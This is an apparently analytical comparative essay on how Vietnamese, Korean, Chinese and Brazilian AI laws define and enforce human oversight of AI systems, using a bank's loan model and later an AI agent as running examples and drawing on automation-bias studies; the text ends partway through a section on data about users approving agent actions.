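Lawyers who advise companies in Vietnam tend to describe the country's AI law as borrowed from the EU. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* says many of its concepts are "lifted" from the EU's AI Act. Le and Do, in *Vietnam's first standalone AI Law*, call it "a clear manifestation of the Brussels effect", meaning the spread of EU rules to countries and companies outside the EU. Nong, in *Novel provisions in the Law on Artificial Intelligence*, also finds that the law's risk-based approach closely resembles the EU's.

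Vietnam's law does resemble the EU's in structure. Like the EU, Vietnam defines a provider as whoever puts a system on the market or into use under its own name or trademark, and it excludes personal use from the definition of a deployer. Both laws also let some providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems and require others to use an outside body.

Vietnam copied less from the EU's AI Act on human control than on any other part. Its legislators left out the five abilities that the Act lists for overseers and added a ban on obstructing human supervision, which has no counterpart among the Act's prohibited practices. Conventus Law argues that Vietnam "goes further than the EU approach" by declaring that AI does not replace human authority or responsibility, so that a human decision-maker stays legally responsible. That is fair with regard to responsibility, but the EU's text goes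 much further on what the responsible person must be able to do.

Some of the Vietnamese law was probably taken from South Korea's AI Act. CSET's translation of the Korean Act defines AI as "the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities", and Article 3(1) of Vietnam's law defines it as "the electronic execution of human intellectual capabilities". Both then list learning, reasoning, perception, judgment and the understanding of language, in that order. The EU's Act defines an AI system but not AI itself. Both Asian laws also define an affected person, a term the EU's Act uses without defining.

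The dates are also consistent with Vietnam borrowing from Korea. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* describes Korea as the first jurisdiction in the Asia-Pacific region with comprehensive AI legislation, and Vietnam passed its law almost a year later. The Vietnamese legal publication Pháp luật và Phát triển has described the Korean Act chapter by chapter, so Vietnamese lawyers have studied it, although that doesn't prove the drafters copied it. According to VJST, the minister responsible, Nguyễn Mạnh Hùng, said the law refers selectively to other countries' laws and experience.

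Commentators on Korea disagree more openly. Eichen places the Act "in the footsteps" of the EU's and Colorado's laws. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that Korea is "charting a starkly different course" and puts industry so far ahead that the regulatory parts are largely symbolic. Yang Seung-yeop (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, an article on the Act and social security, takes a middle position, describing the Act as a mixture of European-style law, which stresses fundamental rights, and American-style law, which promotes industry, with somewhat more weight on industry.

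Yang's account fits the drafting history best. The Act consolidated 19 bills, according to *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database. According to Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), the ministry drew on American, European and Japanese law for the Act's subordinate rules and held more than 70 consultations. The Act's phrase for human control, "management and supervision", is ordinary Korean regulatory language. Korea's workplace safety statute uses almost the same term for the managers who direct production staff.

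Brazil is the clearest case of a country copying the EU and then moving away from it. Its 2023 bill reproduced the EU's five abilities, which senators then cut to four verbs. Vietnam also moved away from the EU when it dropped the right to an explanation in its October draft, which resembled Article 86 of the AI Act. Perhaps drafters in both countries started from the most complete model available, and ministries and companies then objected to the parts that would burden them most.

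Brazil's right to a review, by contrast, goes back to its 2011 law on credit records, which predates the GDPR and the AI Act but not the EU's 1995 data protection directive.

Lawmakers borrowed the EU's wording for risk categories, company roles and assessments, so national laws describe these in similar terms. The case for borrowing is much weaker for human control, where the national texts mostly share a few general nouns.

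### Who holds control

Each country gives a distinctive role in controlling AI to a different party: officials and deployers in Vietnam, the business operator in Korea, the user in China's agent policy, and the affected person in Brazil. But these roles are not a reliable guide to who can actually change an outcome.

In Vietnam, providers and deployers share the duty. Under the decision on high-risk systems, using AI "shall not alter, transfer, or exclude" the powers and responsibilities that agencies, organisations and individuals have under other laws. Vietnam therefore doesn't really give control to anyone new. For example, when a bank buys an AI model, this doesn't change which of its employees can grant loans.

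The emphasis on officials does separate Vietnam from Korea. Article 20 of Korea's General Act on Public Administration, quoted in Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, lets a public authority impose a decision through a fully automated system, but only if another statute provides for the automation and the decision leaves the authority no discretion. Vietnam has no such general permission and keeps the official responsible, although its high-risk list implies that some agencies will let software decide.

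Korea's business operator is harder to identify than the summary suggests. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports on critics who object that some organisations using AI count as mere "users" and have no duties, which could leave out the employer that rejects an applicant. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025) notes that the data protection law lets affected people challenge fully automated decisions, so they hold some power too.

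The description of China is based on a policy document, while the country's binding data protection law gives the right of refusal to the affected person.

Under Brazil's bill, the affected person could start a review, but a reviewer chosen by the company would decide the outcome. Saying that she holds control therefore overstates her power.

Who holds a duty or right depends more on the type of law than on the country. Rules that treat AI as a product put duties on companies, while data protection rules give rights to the people whose data a company uses. Korea, China and Brazil have both kinds of rule. Vietnam's AI law gives affected people the fewest rights. Nong lists this gap among the law's weaknesses.

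### Whether a missing human makes a system high-risk

Of these countries, only Vietnam has binding rules that plainly treat the absence of a human decision as a reason to classify a system as high-risk. Most entries on its list of high-risk systems include this criterion, but the education entries do not.

Korean officials may apply such a test in practice, but Korea's statute doesn't contain one. Brazil's rapporteur rejected the idea, and Taiwan's framework leaves safeguards out of the first assessment of a use. Kazakhstan grades autonomy but attaches no duties to the grades.

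The EU's AI Act also has a narrow exception. Under Article 6(3), a system on the high-risk list can avoid being classified as high-risk if it doesn't materially influence a decision, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, so a model that profiles borrowers would remain high-risk even if a loan officer carefully read each file before signing off.

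Whether a human takes part in a decision matters far more in data protection law. The GDPR and the Chinese, Korean and Brazilian laws all give people rights when a machine makes a decision alone, whatever the system's risk level.

Suppose a bank in Hanoi has an officer independently approve every loan decision its model recommends. The system is not on Vietnam's list, so the bank has no specific duty to supervise the model. It then opens a branch in Seoul with the same software and procedure. Korea lists loan assessment whether or not a person approves each decision, so if the decisions affect customers significantly, the bank must arrange supervision of the system, publish the supervisor's contact details and keep evidence. Without these steps, it would break the Korean Act, unless the ministry treated the officer's approval as decisive.

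If the bank removes the officer and lets the model decide on large loans by itself, the Senate's bill would probably not require anyone to supervise the model in São Paulo, because the bill's high-risk list omits credit scoring. In Hanoi, the model becomes high-risk once the loans reach the State Bank's threshold, and the bank may not use it without a conformity assessment.

### What translation hides and creates

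English translation tends to make these laws look more alike than they are. The government portal's translation of the Vietnamese law uses "oversight" for both "control" in Article 4(2) and "supervision" in Article 14, so the detailed duty in Article 14 seems to repeat the principle in Article 4(2). The National Assembly of Vietnam's original shows that the duty requires less than the principle.

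SGGP's newspaper article *Vietnam enters new era with human-centered AI law* translates the Vietnamese phrase better than either official translation. It uses "human control and the ability to intervene", which keeps both halves of the phrase.

Commentary in English can also add conditions that are not in the law or change who holds a duty. Nong writes that people must retain "meaningful oversight" of AI decisions, but Article 4(2) contains no word for "meaningful". A reader could easily take Nong's wording as proof that Vietnam had adopted the European standard. Bae, Kim & Lee advise Korean companies to incorporate human intervention "where necessary", although Article 34 requires management and supervision without that qualification. VietnamPlus' *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework* states that "developers" must build in human oversight, but the statute puts that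 duty on providers and defines developers separately.

The most confusing term is "user". When a bank uses a developer's AI for loans, the loan officer is a user under Vietnam's law, while the loan applicant is one under the Korean Act. But in English summaries of the Korean Act by Baker Botts and Bae, Kim & Lee, the "user" is the company that offers a service with the developer's AI, which here is the bank. A compliance officer who collected every duty of "users" from these documents would mix up the duties of all three.

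Translation can create differences too. Korea's *gamdok* is usually translated as "supervision" and the 監督 in Taiwan's principle as "oversight", but they are the same word, because *gamdok* is the Korean reading of those two characters. The real difference is that Korea requires it of companies, while Taiwan only asks the government to allow it.

Native-language texts are therefore worth checking even for a short comparison, especially now that publishers use machine translation. BizHankook's *World's First 'AI Framework Act' Goes Into Full Effect*, an English article on Korea's high-impact standards, carries a warning that AI translated it and may have introduced errors.

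### OECD and UNESCO principles

Some of what looks like EU influence comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that adopted principles on AI in 2019. The G20, which includes China, Brazil and India, drew on them for its own principles the same year. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, and the EU adopted a nearly identical one. Vietnam's Article 3(2) has the same elements: varying levels of autonomy, explicit or implicit objectives, and outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Vietnam and the EU could both have copied the OECD, so the similarity doesn't show that Vietnam copied the EU.

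The Brazilian bill makes human review depend on context and the "state of the art". This odd feature may also come from the OECD, whose 2019 principles called for safeguards, such as a capacity for human determination, that suited the context and the state of the art. That makes sense as general advice to engineers, but Brazil's drafters seem to have turned it into a condition on an individual's right, which gives a company an excuse not to provide a reviewer.

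In 2024 the OECD replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight". It also called for ways to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm. This language is more specific than anything the Vietnamese and Korean statutes require of a supervisor, but it is not legally binding.

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Under the recommendation, people may choose to cede control to AI in limited contexts, but AI can never replace ultimate human responsibility. Vietnam's Article 4(2) contains much the same idea, so the feature that Conventus Law considers distinctive may have come from UNESCO. Japan's guideline, under which people decide the scope and conditions of AI use, fits the passage on ceding control equally well.

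A principle that fits both Vietnam's law and Japan's voluntary guidance can't do much to make them converge. It gives legislators common words, but each country still chooses who holds control and when.

The OECD's due diligence guidance for companies may have more practical effect. For each step, it lists the corresponding provisions of existing AI risk frameworks and gives practical examples, which are not meant as a complete checklist. A company operating in several countries could use it to build one procedure for all of them, even if the legal definitions never changed.

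### What technical standards can settle

Standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC are more detailed. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks. NYCU, a Taiwanese university, said it hoped Korea would consider both when specifying the safety duties for very large models. Korea's Act has an article on standardising AI technology, according to the list of headings from KLRI (2026), the country's legislation research institute. Korea's ministry has already borrowed from an international standard to describe how people and AI systems can share decisions.

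Vietnam gives standards a more direct legal role. Under Article 13, if technical standards or regulations exist for AI systems, a high-risk system must also be assessed under the law on standards. Article 14 requires deployers to keep complying with those standards and regulations while the system is in use. Vietnamese law generally treats standards as voluntary and technical regulations as compulsory. The government could therefore give "intervene" a precise meaning without amending the statute by putting an international test for stopping a system into a technical regulation. If Korea adopted the same test, engineers in both countries would build the same stop function.

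Laws that share a technical standard might still give the power to stop a system to different people. A standard can specify how quickly a system must stop, but legislators have to decide whether the bank, its officer or the applicant may demand that it stop. The person with that power may not even have to be human under the technical definition. ISO/IEC 22989, the standard on AI terminology, defines controllability as a property that lets "a human or another external agent" intervene in a system's functioning. A scoring model that only a monitoring program could shut down would be controllable in that sense, but it would not meet Article 4(2) of Vietnam's AI law, which requires human control.

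## Can the duties be enforced?

A bank could name a credit officer as the supervisor of its scoring model, then give her so many files that she never questions a result. Whether the bank is held accountable depends on who notices, which records officials can demand, and whether this failure carries a fine. The Chinese column below covers the data protection law because the Opinions on agents set no penalties.

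| | Vietnam (AI law) | South Korea (AI Basic Act) | China (data protection law) | Brazil (Senate text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who might notice | Inspectors; anyone who complains | Ministry; anyone who reports a breach | Regulator; affected person | Regulator; affected person |
| Records | Technical files, logs, training data | Evidence of the measures taken | Impact assessments, contracts, processing records | Record of the degree of supervision |
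| Likely first step | Reclassification or suspension | Corrective order | Corrective order, warning | Warning or fine |
| Highest fine for a company | Not yet set | 30 million won, for disobeying an order | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover | 2% of Brazilian revenue, up to R$50 million per breach |
| From when | March 2026; 2027 for older systems | January 2027 at the earliest, with exceptions | November 2021 | No date, since it is a bill |

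### Vietnam: inspections without a scale of fines

Article 10 of Vietnam's AI law ties inspection to risk. Officials inspect high-risk systems periodically and whenever they see signs of a violation. They monitor medium-risk systems through reports, random samples and independent assessments, and check low-risk systems only after an incident or complaint, or when safety requires it. Our bank's system is probably no longer classed as high-risk because an officer approves each loan, so the bank can expect no routine inspection. A refused applicant could prompt an inspection by complaining, but she would not learn from the refusal letter that the officer had spent four seconds on her file.

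Under Article 28, a company under inspection must hand over technical files, system logs, training data and other information that officials need to find the cause of a violation or decide who is liable. Because our bank's model is not on the high-risk list, an inspector could demand logs that nobody was required to create.

The ministry does little checking before a system goes into use. Tilleke & Gibbins explain that a provider declares its own classification on a national portal, which automatically issues an identification code. The government's online newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, reports in *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026) that the portal opened on 28 August 2026. That was almost four months after the decree that relies on it took effect. In May, VCI Legal's *Vietnam’s New AI Decree 142* (2026) also found it unclear which organisations were licensed to carry out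 conformity assessments. A shortage of assessors would mainly delay the six kinds of system that need outside certification.

If inspectors find a false or inconsistent declaration, they can require the provider to reclassify the system or supply more documents, and they can suspend the system's use. They must also publish their conclusions. They can do all this without a scale of fines, and a bank that had to switch off its credit model for a month would probably lose far more than it would pay in a fine.

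Article 29 of Vietnam's AI law provides for administrative sanctions, or prosecution in serious cases, but leaves the details of the sanctions to the government. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law*, written while the bill was before the legislature, explained that fines would be unenforceable until the government issued a sanctioning decree. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have issued one for the AI law.

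Vietnam's Decree 401 is an unlikely basis for fining our bank. It sets fines in the digital technology industry of up to 100 million dong for individuals and 200 million (under US$8,000) for organisations, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Amendes jusqu’à 200 millions de dôngs dans le secteur des technologies numériques* (2026) lists the main offences, which include failing to supply data to an industry database, obstructing lawful business and lying to obtain subsidies, but not disabling or neglecting human supervision. The AI law also repealed the AI chapter of the digital technology statute that the decree enforces. Le Courrier gives the decree's start date as 22 November, but Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) and Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số*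 (2026) give 22 December.

Decree 415 covers science and technology, including breaches of the rules for supervised trials, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Quy định về xử phạt vi phạm quy định trong cơ chế* (2026). AI trials follow the law on science, technology and innovation, so the decree may apply to a company that breaks the conditions of its trial. If so, a start-up testing a credit model under official supervision could be fined sooner than a bank using one on the open market.

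Under Article 35, systems already running on 1 March 2026 have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in health care, education and finance. Baker McKenzie put the deadlines at 1 March and 1 September 2027. The authority can stop one of these systems before its deadline if the system poses a risk of serious harm. A credit model launched after March 2026 gets no extra time under Article 35, though Morrison Foerster note that the decision listing high-risk systems has its own transitional periods.

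### Liability when everyone followed the rules

Vietnam's compensation rule is stricter than its inspection rules. Article 29(2) requires the deployer to compensate the injured party when a high-risk system causes damage despite being managed, operated and used as the regulations require. The deployer may then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer, subject to their contract. The deployer is exempt only if the injured party intentionally caused all of the damage, or if there was force majeure or an emergency. If an outsider hacks the system, they are liable, along with any deployer or provider whose fault let the attack succeed.

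A hospital therefore can't defend itself by proving that a surgeon supervised the robot correctly. Unlike a duty to keep documents, this gives the hospital a financial reason to care whether supervision prevents injuries. The law also encourages deployers to insure themselves, and an insurer might well examine the surgeon's workload more closely than an inspector would.

But the rule covers only high-risk systems, so our bank escaped this liability, along with the design and logging duties, when it added its approving officer. Someone harmed by its model must rely on ordinary civil law and will probably need to show that the bank did something wrong.

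### South Korea: a fine for disobeying an order

In Korea, failing to supervise a high-impact system is not itself a ground for a fine. Cooley lists the grounds as failing to tell users about the AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, violating a corrective order and refusing an inspection. If a bank failed to supervise its system, the ministry would first have to investigate and order it to provide proper supervision. The bank would owe up to 30 million won (about US$21,000) only if it disobeyed that order, even if it had ignored the duty for years.

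Even the maximum fine is probably less than a credit officer's annual salary, so the fine alone gives a company little reason to hire one. By comparison, the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of its oversight duties, once those duties apply. The Korean ministry's power to suspend a service that threatens safety is a stronger deterrent than the fine, although mere carelessness with a loan model may not count as a threat to safety.

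The ministry has also deferred most enforcement. Its grace period lasts at least one year from the Act's start, until 22 January 2027 at the earliest. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, says it covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines. The pause in investigations matters more than the delay in fines, because without an investigation there is no order for the bank to disobey. The US International Trade Administration adds that the ministry may still act in exceptional cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. A model that systematically refused disabled applicants might qualify, but a supervisor's failure to read the files probably wouldn't unless somebody could show what harm followed.

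Before the Act took effect, IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, called the deferral of fines "multi-year" and quoted the ministry's aim of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". A deferral of "at least one year" could last several years. The duty to supervise has still applied since January 2026, and a court hearing a claim for damages could consider a breach even if the ministry was not issuing fines.

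The duties are harder to enforce against foreign companies. The Act requires large ones to appoint a representative in Korea to answer official inquiries. According to the International Trade Administration, the thresholds are yearly revenue of 1 trillion won, AI service revenue of 10 billion won, or a million average daily users in Korea. A smaller company may have to appoint a representative if it is fined for ignoring an order, but by then the ministry has already investigated it without one.

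Government contracts may do more than the fines to enforce the duties. South Korean state agencies must give priority to products that have been assessed for their effects on fundamental rights, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. Those assessments have to describe how people use the system, so a company that sells software to ministries has a commercial reason to document what its supervisors do, but less reason to find out whether they do it well.

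### China: older statutes with larger penalties

The Opinions on agents mention filing, testing and recall, but a regulator who wanted to punish a company today would use an older law, the Personal Information Protection Law. It lets officials question staff, copy contracts and records, and inspect equipment. They can order the company to correct a breach and fine it up to 1 million yuan if it refuses. In serious cases the maximum rises to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, and officials can also fine responsible managers up to 1 million yuan and ban them from senior posts.

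In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China used such powers to fine the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan under this and two other statutes, and it fined two of the company's executives 1 million yuan each. That case concerned the collection and security of data. Article 24 sets no standard for the review, so a refused borrower's complaint would be harder to prove if someone had at least glanced at her application.

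The borrower may sue if the bank rejects her request to exercise her rights. A company whose data processing harms someone is liable unless it can prove that it was not at fault, though the borrower still has to show that she suffered harm. Few rules in this field put the burden of proof on the party that holds the logs.

Penalties under the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms are much smaller. The authorities can warn a platform that offers no way to turn off personalised recommendations and order it to add one. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can stop it from posting new content and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The stoppage is the more serious penalty for a large platform, since a fine of that size is trivial to it. The authorities can also revoke a filing that a company obtained with false information.

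Consumer law lets authorities order a recall when defective goods endanger people or property. A phone with a dangerous preinstalled agent seems to qualify. It is less clear that an agent on a remote server counts as goods, so a regulator would more likely use its powers over data or network security to stop it. For new phones, the industry ministry can withhold the network access licence.

### Brazil: fines in a bill and a regulator already at work

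The Senate text would let the authorities fine a company up to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per breach. They could also suspend or ban an AI system. The data protection authority (ANPD) would coordinate a network of sector regulators, so the central bank would presumably deal with a bank's credit model. Judges could shift the burden of proof to the company when proving a claim would be excessively difficult for the victim.

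None of this is in force, but the ANPD can already impose fines up to the same limits under the data protection law. It can also act quickly. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, with a penalty of R$50,000 a day for non-compliance, and lifted the order in August after Meta agreed to changes. But a bank that responds to a refused borrower's request for review by rerunning its model may not have broken any rule the ANPD could enforce.

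### What could prove that oversight was real

The Dutch authority fined Uber over decisions in which it found no human involvement. Our bank is a harder case because it has a procedure and an officer who signs 400 times a day.

*Design documents* show that a stop button exists and which staff may use it. They are a good first request because a company that can't produce them has probably not built the controls. But they describe the system as its designers intended it, so they can't show that the officer knows where the button is.

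*Logs* record who opened a file, what the model recommended and what the person did. They are difficult to dispute if the company can't edit them afterwards. Such logs would make Vietnam's ban on falsifying supervision mechanisms much easier to enforce. They also make the next two measures possible.

Review times are useful mainly for proving that a review was inadequate. Nobody can read a twelve-page application in three seconds, so a log full of three-second approvals is close to conclusive. A ten-minute review proves much less, since the officer might have left the file open without reading it. If regulators required a minimum time, companies could easily disable the "approve" button until that time had passed.

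*Override rates* are an attractive measure, but they are easy to misread because they don't show how many of the model's errors a reviewer caught. Suppose an officer overrides the model in 10 of 1,000 decisions, a rate of 1%. If the model made exactly 10 errors and she corrected them all, she made no mistakes. If it made 100 errors, she missed at least 90. She might even have overridden 10 correct decisions and caught no errors.

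A target for overrides would therefore be a mistake. An officer who had to reject 5% of recommendations could meet the target by rejecting every twentieth one. A regulator needs to know how many errors were made, which an independent expert can estimate by re-examining a random sample of files from scratch. This works for arithmetic mistakes and missing documents, but less well for loan decisions, where two competent officers may disagree and nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

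*Planted errors* avoid much of this difficulty because the tester knows the right answer. The bank adds invented applications that carry deliberately wrong recommendations to the officer's queue and counts how many of the errors she catches. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

If the officer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her detection rate is 60%. Suppose she also correctly overrode 10 real decisions in the same period. If real errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones, those 10 are roughly 60% of the model's errors, so the model made about 17 errors and about 7 reached customers. This estimate is rough, because with only 50 tests the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%, but it is still far more informative than an override rate of 1%.

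The planted errors must also be rare. In a 2005 experiment in *Nature*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for objects in simulated baggage images. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A test that fills the queue with mistakes will therefore make the officer look more vigilant than she is. If the bank planted errors in 1% of its 400 daily files, it would need about two and a half weeks to plant 50, which is slow but feasible.

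The Vietnamese, Korean and Chinese statutes and the Brazilian bill don't expressly require companies to measure any of this. A Brazilian regulator could perhaps ask for such measurements under the proposed duty to record the degree of supervision, and a Korean company could include test results in the evidence it already has to keep. Vietnam's sector ministries could add such tests to their detailed rules.

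### How well people catch a machine's errors

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they call for. Green also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt bad algorithms and for the vendors to avoid blame. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both.

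Later experiments mostly support Green's first point. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports the one closest to our bank. In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The system discriminated in some cases and was designed to be fair in others. The professionals were equally likely to follow its advice either way, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, some said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the system. The failure was therefore partly due to the professionals' instructions, which an employer can change.

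Wilson and colleagues found something similar in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), where 528 people screened job applicants alongside a simulated AI system. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations selected candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes 13% more often. Preparation therefore helped, but not enough to make the officer a reliable safeguard.

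These two studies concern bias, which can be invisible in a single file. A wrong diagnosis should be easier to notice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors in Pakistan would notice errors in AI advice. They randomly divided 44 doctors into two groups and gave each doctor 75 minutes to work through six written cases. One group could consult correct advice from ChatGPT. The other group could consult ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

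The doctors had competence, authority, information and about twelve minutes per case, and had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Their conditions were much better than those of our officer, who had 72 seconds. The sample was small and no real patients were at risk, which may have made the doctors less careful. Still, the result casts doubt on any law that treats training and time as sufficient.

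More experience seems to help people catch an AI system's mistakes, but only partly. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The figures for the most experienced were 82% and 46%.

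*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) provides contrary evidence from real work at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the software to show staff some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes needed a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each family and could form their own view. A loan officer who sees only the score and the data behind it has much less information for judging whether the score is wrong.

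Better models won't necessarily make the overseer's job easier. If a model errs in one case in 1,000 instead of one in 50, fewer people suffer, but an officer may go days without seeing a mistake and, as the baggage experiment suggests, will probably be worse at spotting the next one.

### Why a named person and a stop button still matter

Defenders of these duties can accept all of this evidence and still want a person in charge. Experiments on oversight mostly test whether someone notices an error in a file, but many serious failures are discovered in other ways, such as through a customer's complaint, a journalist or a sudden jump in refusals. Somebody must then have the authority and a working way to stop the system. An officer can switch off the model within a minute of hearing about a fault, even if she would never have found it herself.

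Publishing the officer's name, as Korea requires, also lets a refused applicant, a reporter or an inspector know whom to call. The officer can't then claim that someone else was responsible for the model, and she may insist on better tools once her name is on the website. These benefits don't depend on how well she reviews individual files.

The officer risks taking the blame for a system she had no real chance of controlling. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in 2019, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Vietnam's compensation rule is better in this respect because the organisation, which sets the officer's workload, has to pay.

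This defence supports requiring a stop mechanism and a responsible person for every significant system. It does not support treating that person's approval as proof that the system is safe, which is roughly what Vietnam's high-risk list does for loans. A government could keep the exemption but grant it only if the bank's loan officer caught most of the errors deliberately planted in a test. Otherwise the model would stay on the high-risk list, subject to logging and design duties that might help the officer do better.

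## How the definitions apply to AI agents

The loan officer in the earlier examples had 400 files a day, each with a single recommendation that she could accept or reject. Suppose the bank now buys an AI agent that reads loan applications, asks applicants for missing documents, changes the repayment terms of existing loans and moves money. The agent takes 600 actions a day. Approving each one in 30 seconds would take staff five hours a day, and 30 seconds is too short to judge whether a borrower should get another six months to pay.

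The actions also differ greatly in importance. On an ordinary day, the agent might read files and look up records 500 times, request documents 50 times, change repayment terms 30 times and move money 20 times. If the officer spent her five hours only on the 50 actions that change terms or move money, she would have six minutes for each.

### Vietnam: limits on what an agent may pay

Under Article 4(2) of Vietnam's AI law, people must be able to intervene in all 600 actions, but the officer does not have to see any of them in advance. The State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank, sets much more detailed rules for banks and e-wallet companies in Circular 53/2026, which is binding and took effect on 15 November 2026.

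According to Tuoi Tre News' *AI transactions exceeding $3,800 classified as high-risk in Vietnam* (2026), the high-risk category starts at about $380 per payment for an individual customer, so the headline is misleading.

| Automatic payments by AI | Individual customer | Institutional customer |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk if one payment exceeds | 10 million dong ($380) | 50 million dong ($1,900) |
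| High-risk if the day's total exceeds | 20 million dong ($760) | 100 million dong ($3,800) |
| Most that AI may pay in a day | 100 million dong ($3,800) | 500 million dong ($19,000) |

The daily totals matter because an agent can easily split a payment. If it made three payments of 8 million dong for one customer in a day, each would be under the single-payment threshold, but the third would take the day's total over 20 million. The circular also sets the loan threshold that the Prime Minister's list of high-risk systems had left to the State Bank. A system that makes lending decisions automatically is high-risk for loans of 50 million dong (about $1,900) or more.

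A person presumably has to decide on payments above the daily maximum. Hoang Minh Tien, an official at the State Bank, described the limits that way when the circular was a draft, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam considers $3,800 cap on AI-approved banking transactions* (2026).

The circular gives supervisors more power than the AI law does. According to VnExpress' *Ngân hàng phải giám sát liên tục với hệ thống AI* (2026), supervisors must have the authority and competence to override, adjust or suspend the system's decisions, and be able to trigger an emergency cut-off that stops or isolates the system. Neither newspaper's account mentions how much time supervisors must have.

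Our bank could still keep the agent's payments out of the high-risk category by having an officer approve the large ones. Even if all 20 daily payments were large, approving them at 30 seconds each would take her ten minutes. Under the AI law alone, her approval could free the bank from any specific duty to make supervision possible. The circular seems to close part of this gap. It requires mechanisms for human supervision and intervention in banks' AI generally, but continuous monitoring only for high-risk systems.

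If a customer complains about an automated decision, the bank must also arrange a human review and use its outcome as the final basis for resolving the complaint. The AI law gives customers no such right. But a loan applicant who has no account at the bank may not count as a customer.

The circular is less clear about changes to repayment terms. When the agent gives a borrower six more months to repay, it makes no payment and arguably grants no new credit, so neither threshold clearly applies. A borrower could lose more from a bad change to a ten-year loan than from a wrong payment of 11 million dong.

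Banks already using an agent also have two deadlines. The Prime Minister of Vietnam gave financial systems already in use on 15 August 2026 until September 2027 to meet the AI law's high-risk duties. The circular gives systems in use before 15 November 2026 only until 1 March 2027.

Perhaps few Vietnamese banks have such an agent yet. An executive at a state-owned bank told VnExpress that people still take part in payments at most banks, and that staff at the executive's own bank still check loan approvals.

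### The same agent in Seoul, Shanghai and São Paulo

In South Korea, the agent is probably high-impact if it decides on loan applications, and the bank must then have a person supervise it. One supervisor can cover all 600 actions without having to approve any particular one. A borrower might try to use the data protection law, which covers fully automated decisions, to refuse a change of terms. The bank would answer that the change was necessary for the loan contract.

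In China, the bank could sort the agent's work into the three tiers of the May 2026 Opinions on agents. Reading files would be an autonomous decision, moving money would be an authorised one, and entering a manager's password would be reserved for the manager. The Opinions aren't binding, and they let the bank decide which tasks belong in each tier. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law gives the borrower a right to refuse decisions made by a machine alone. That right could cover some of the 30 daily changes to repayment terms, but it is unlikely to cover a request for a payslip.

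Brazil's bill would probably not require anyone to supervise the agent, because the Senate's high-risk list omits credit scoring. If Congress added credit scoring to the list, the bank might argue that five hours of approvals a day was a disproportionate effort. That argument would be weak, because one person could supervise the agent without approving every action. Under Brazil's data protection law, which is already in force, the bank could let the agent review its own change to a borrower's loan.

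None of these texts forbids a bank to use such an agent. The clearest prohibition is Vietnam's daily maximum on automatic payments.

### How often users approve and interrupt

The most detailed data from 2026 on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, using Claude itself to classify many of them. People with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

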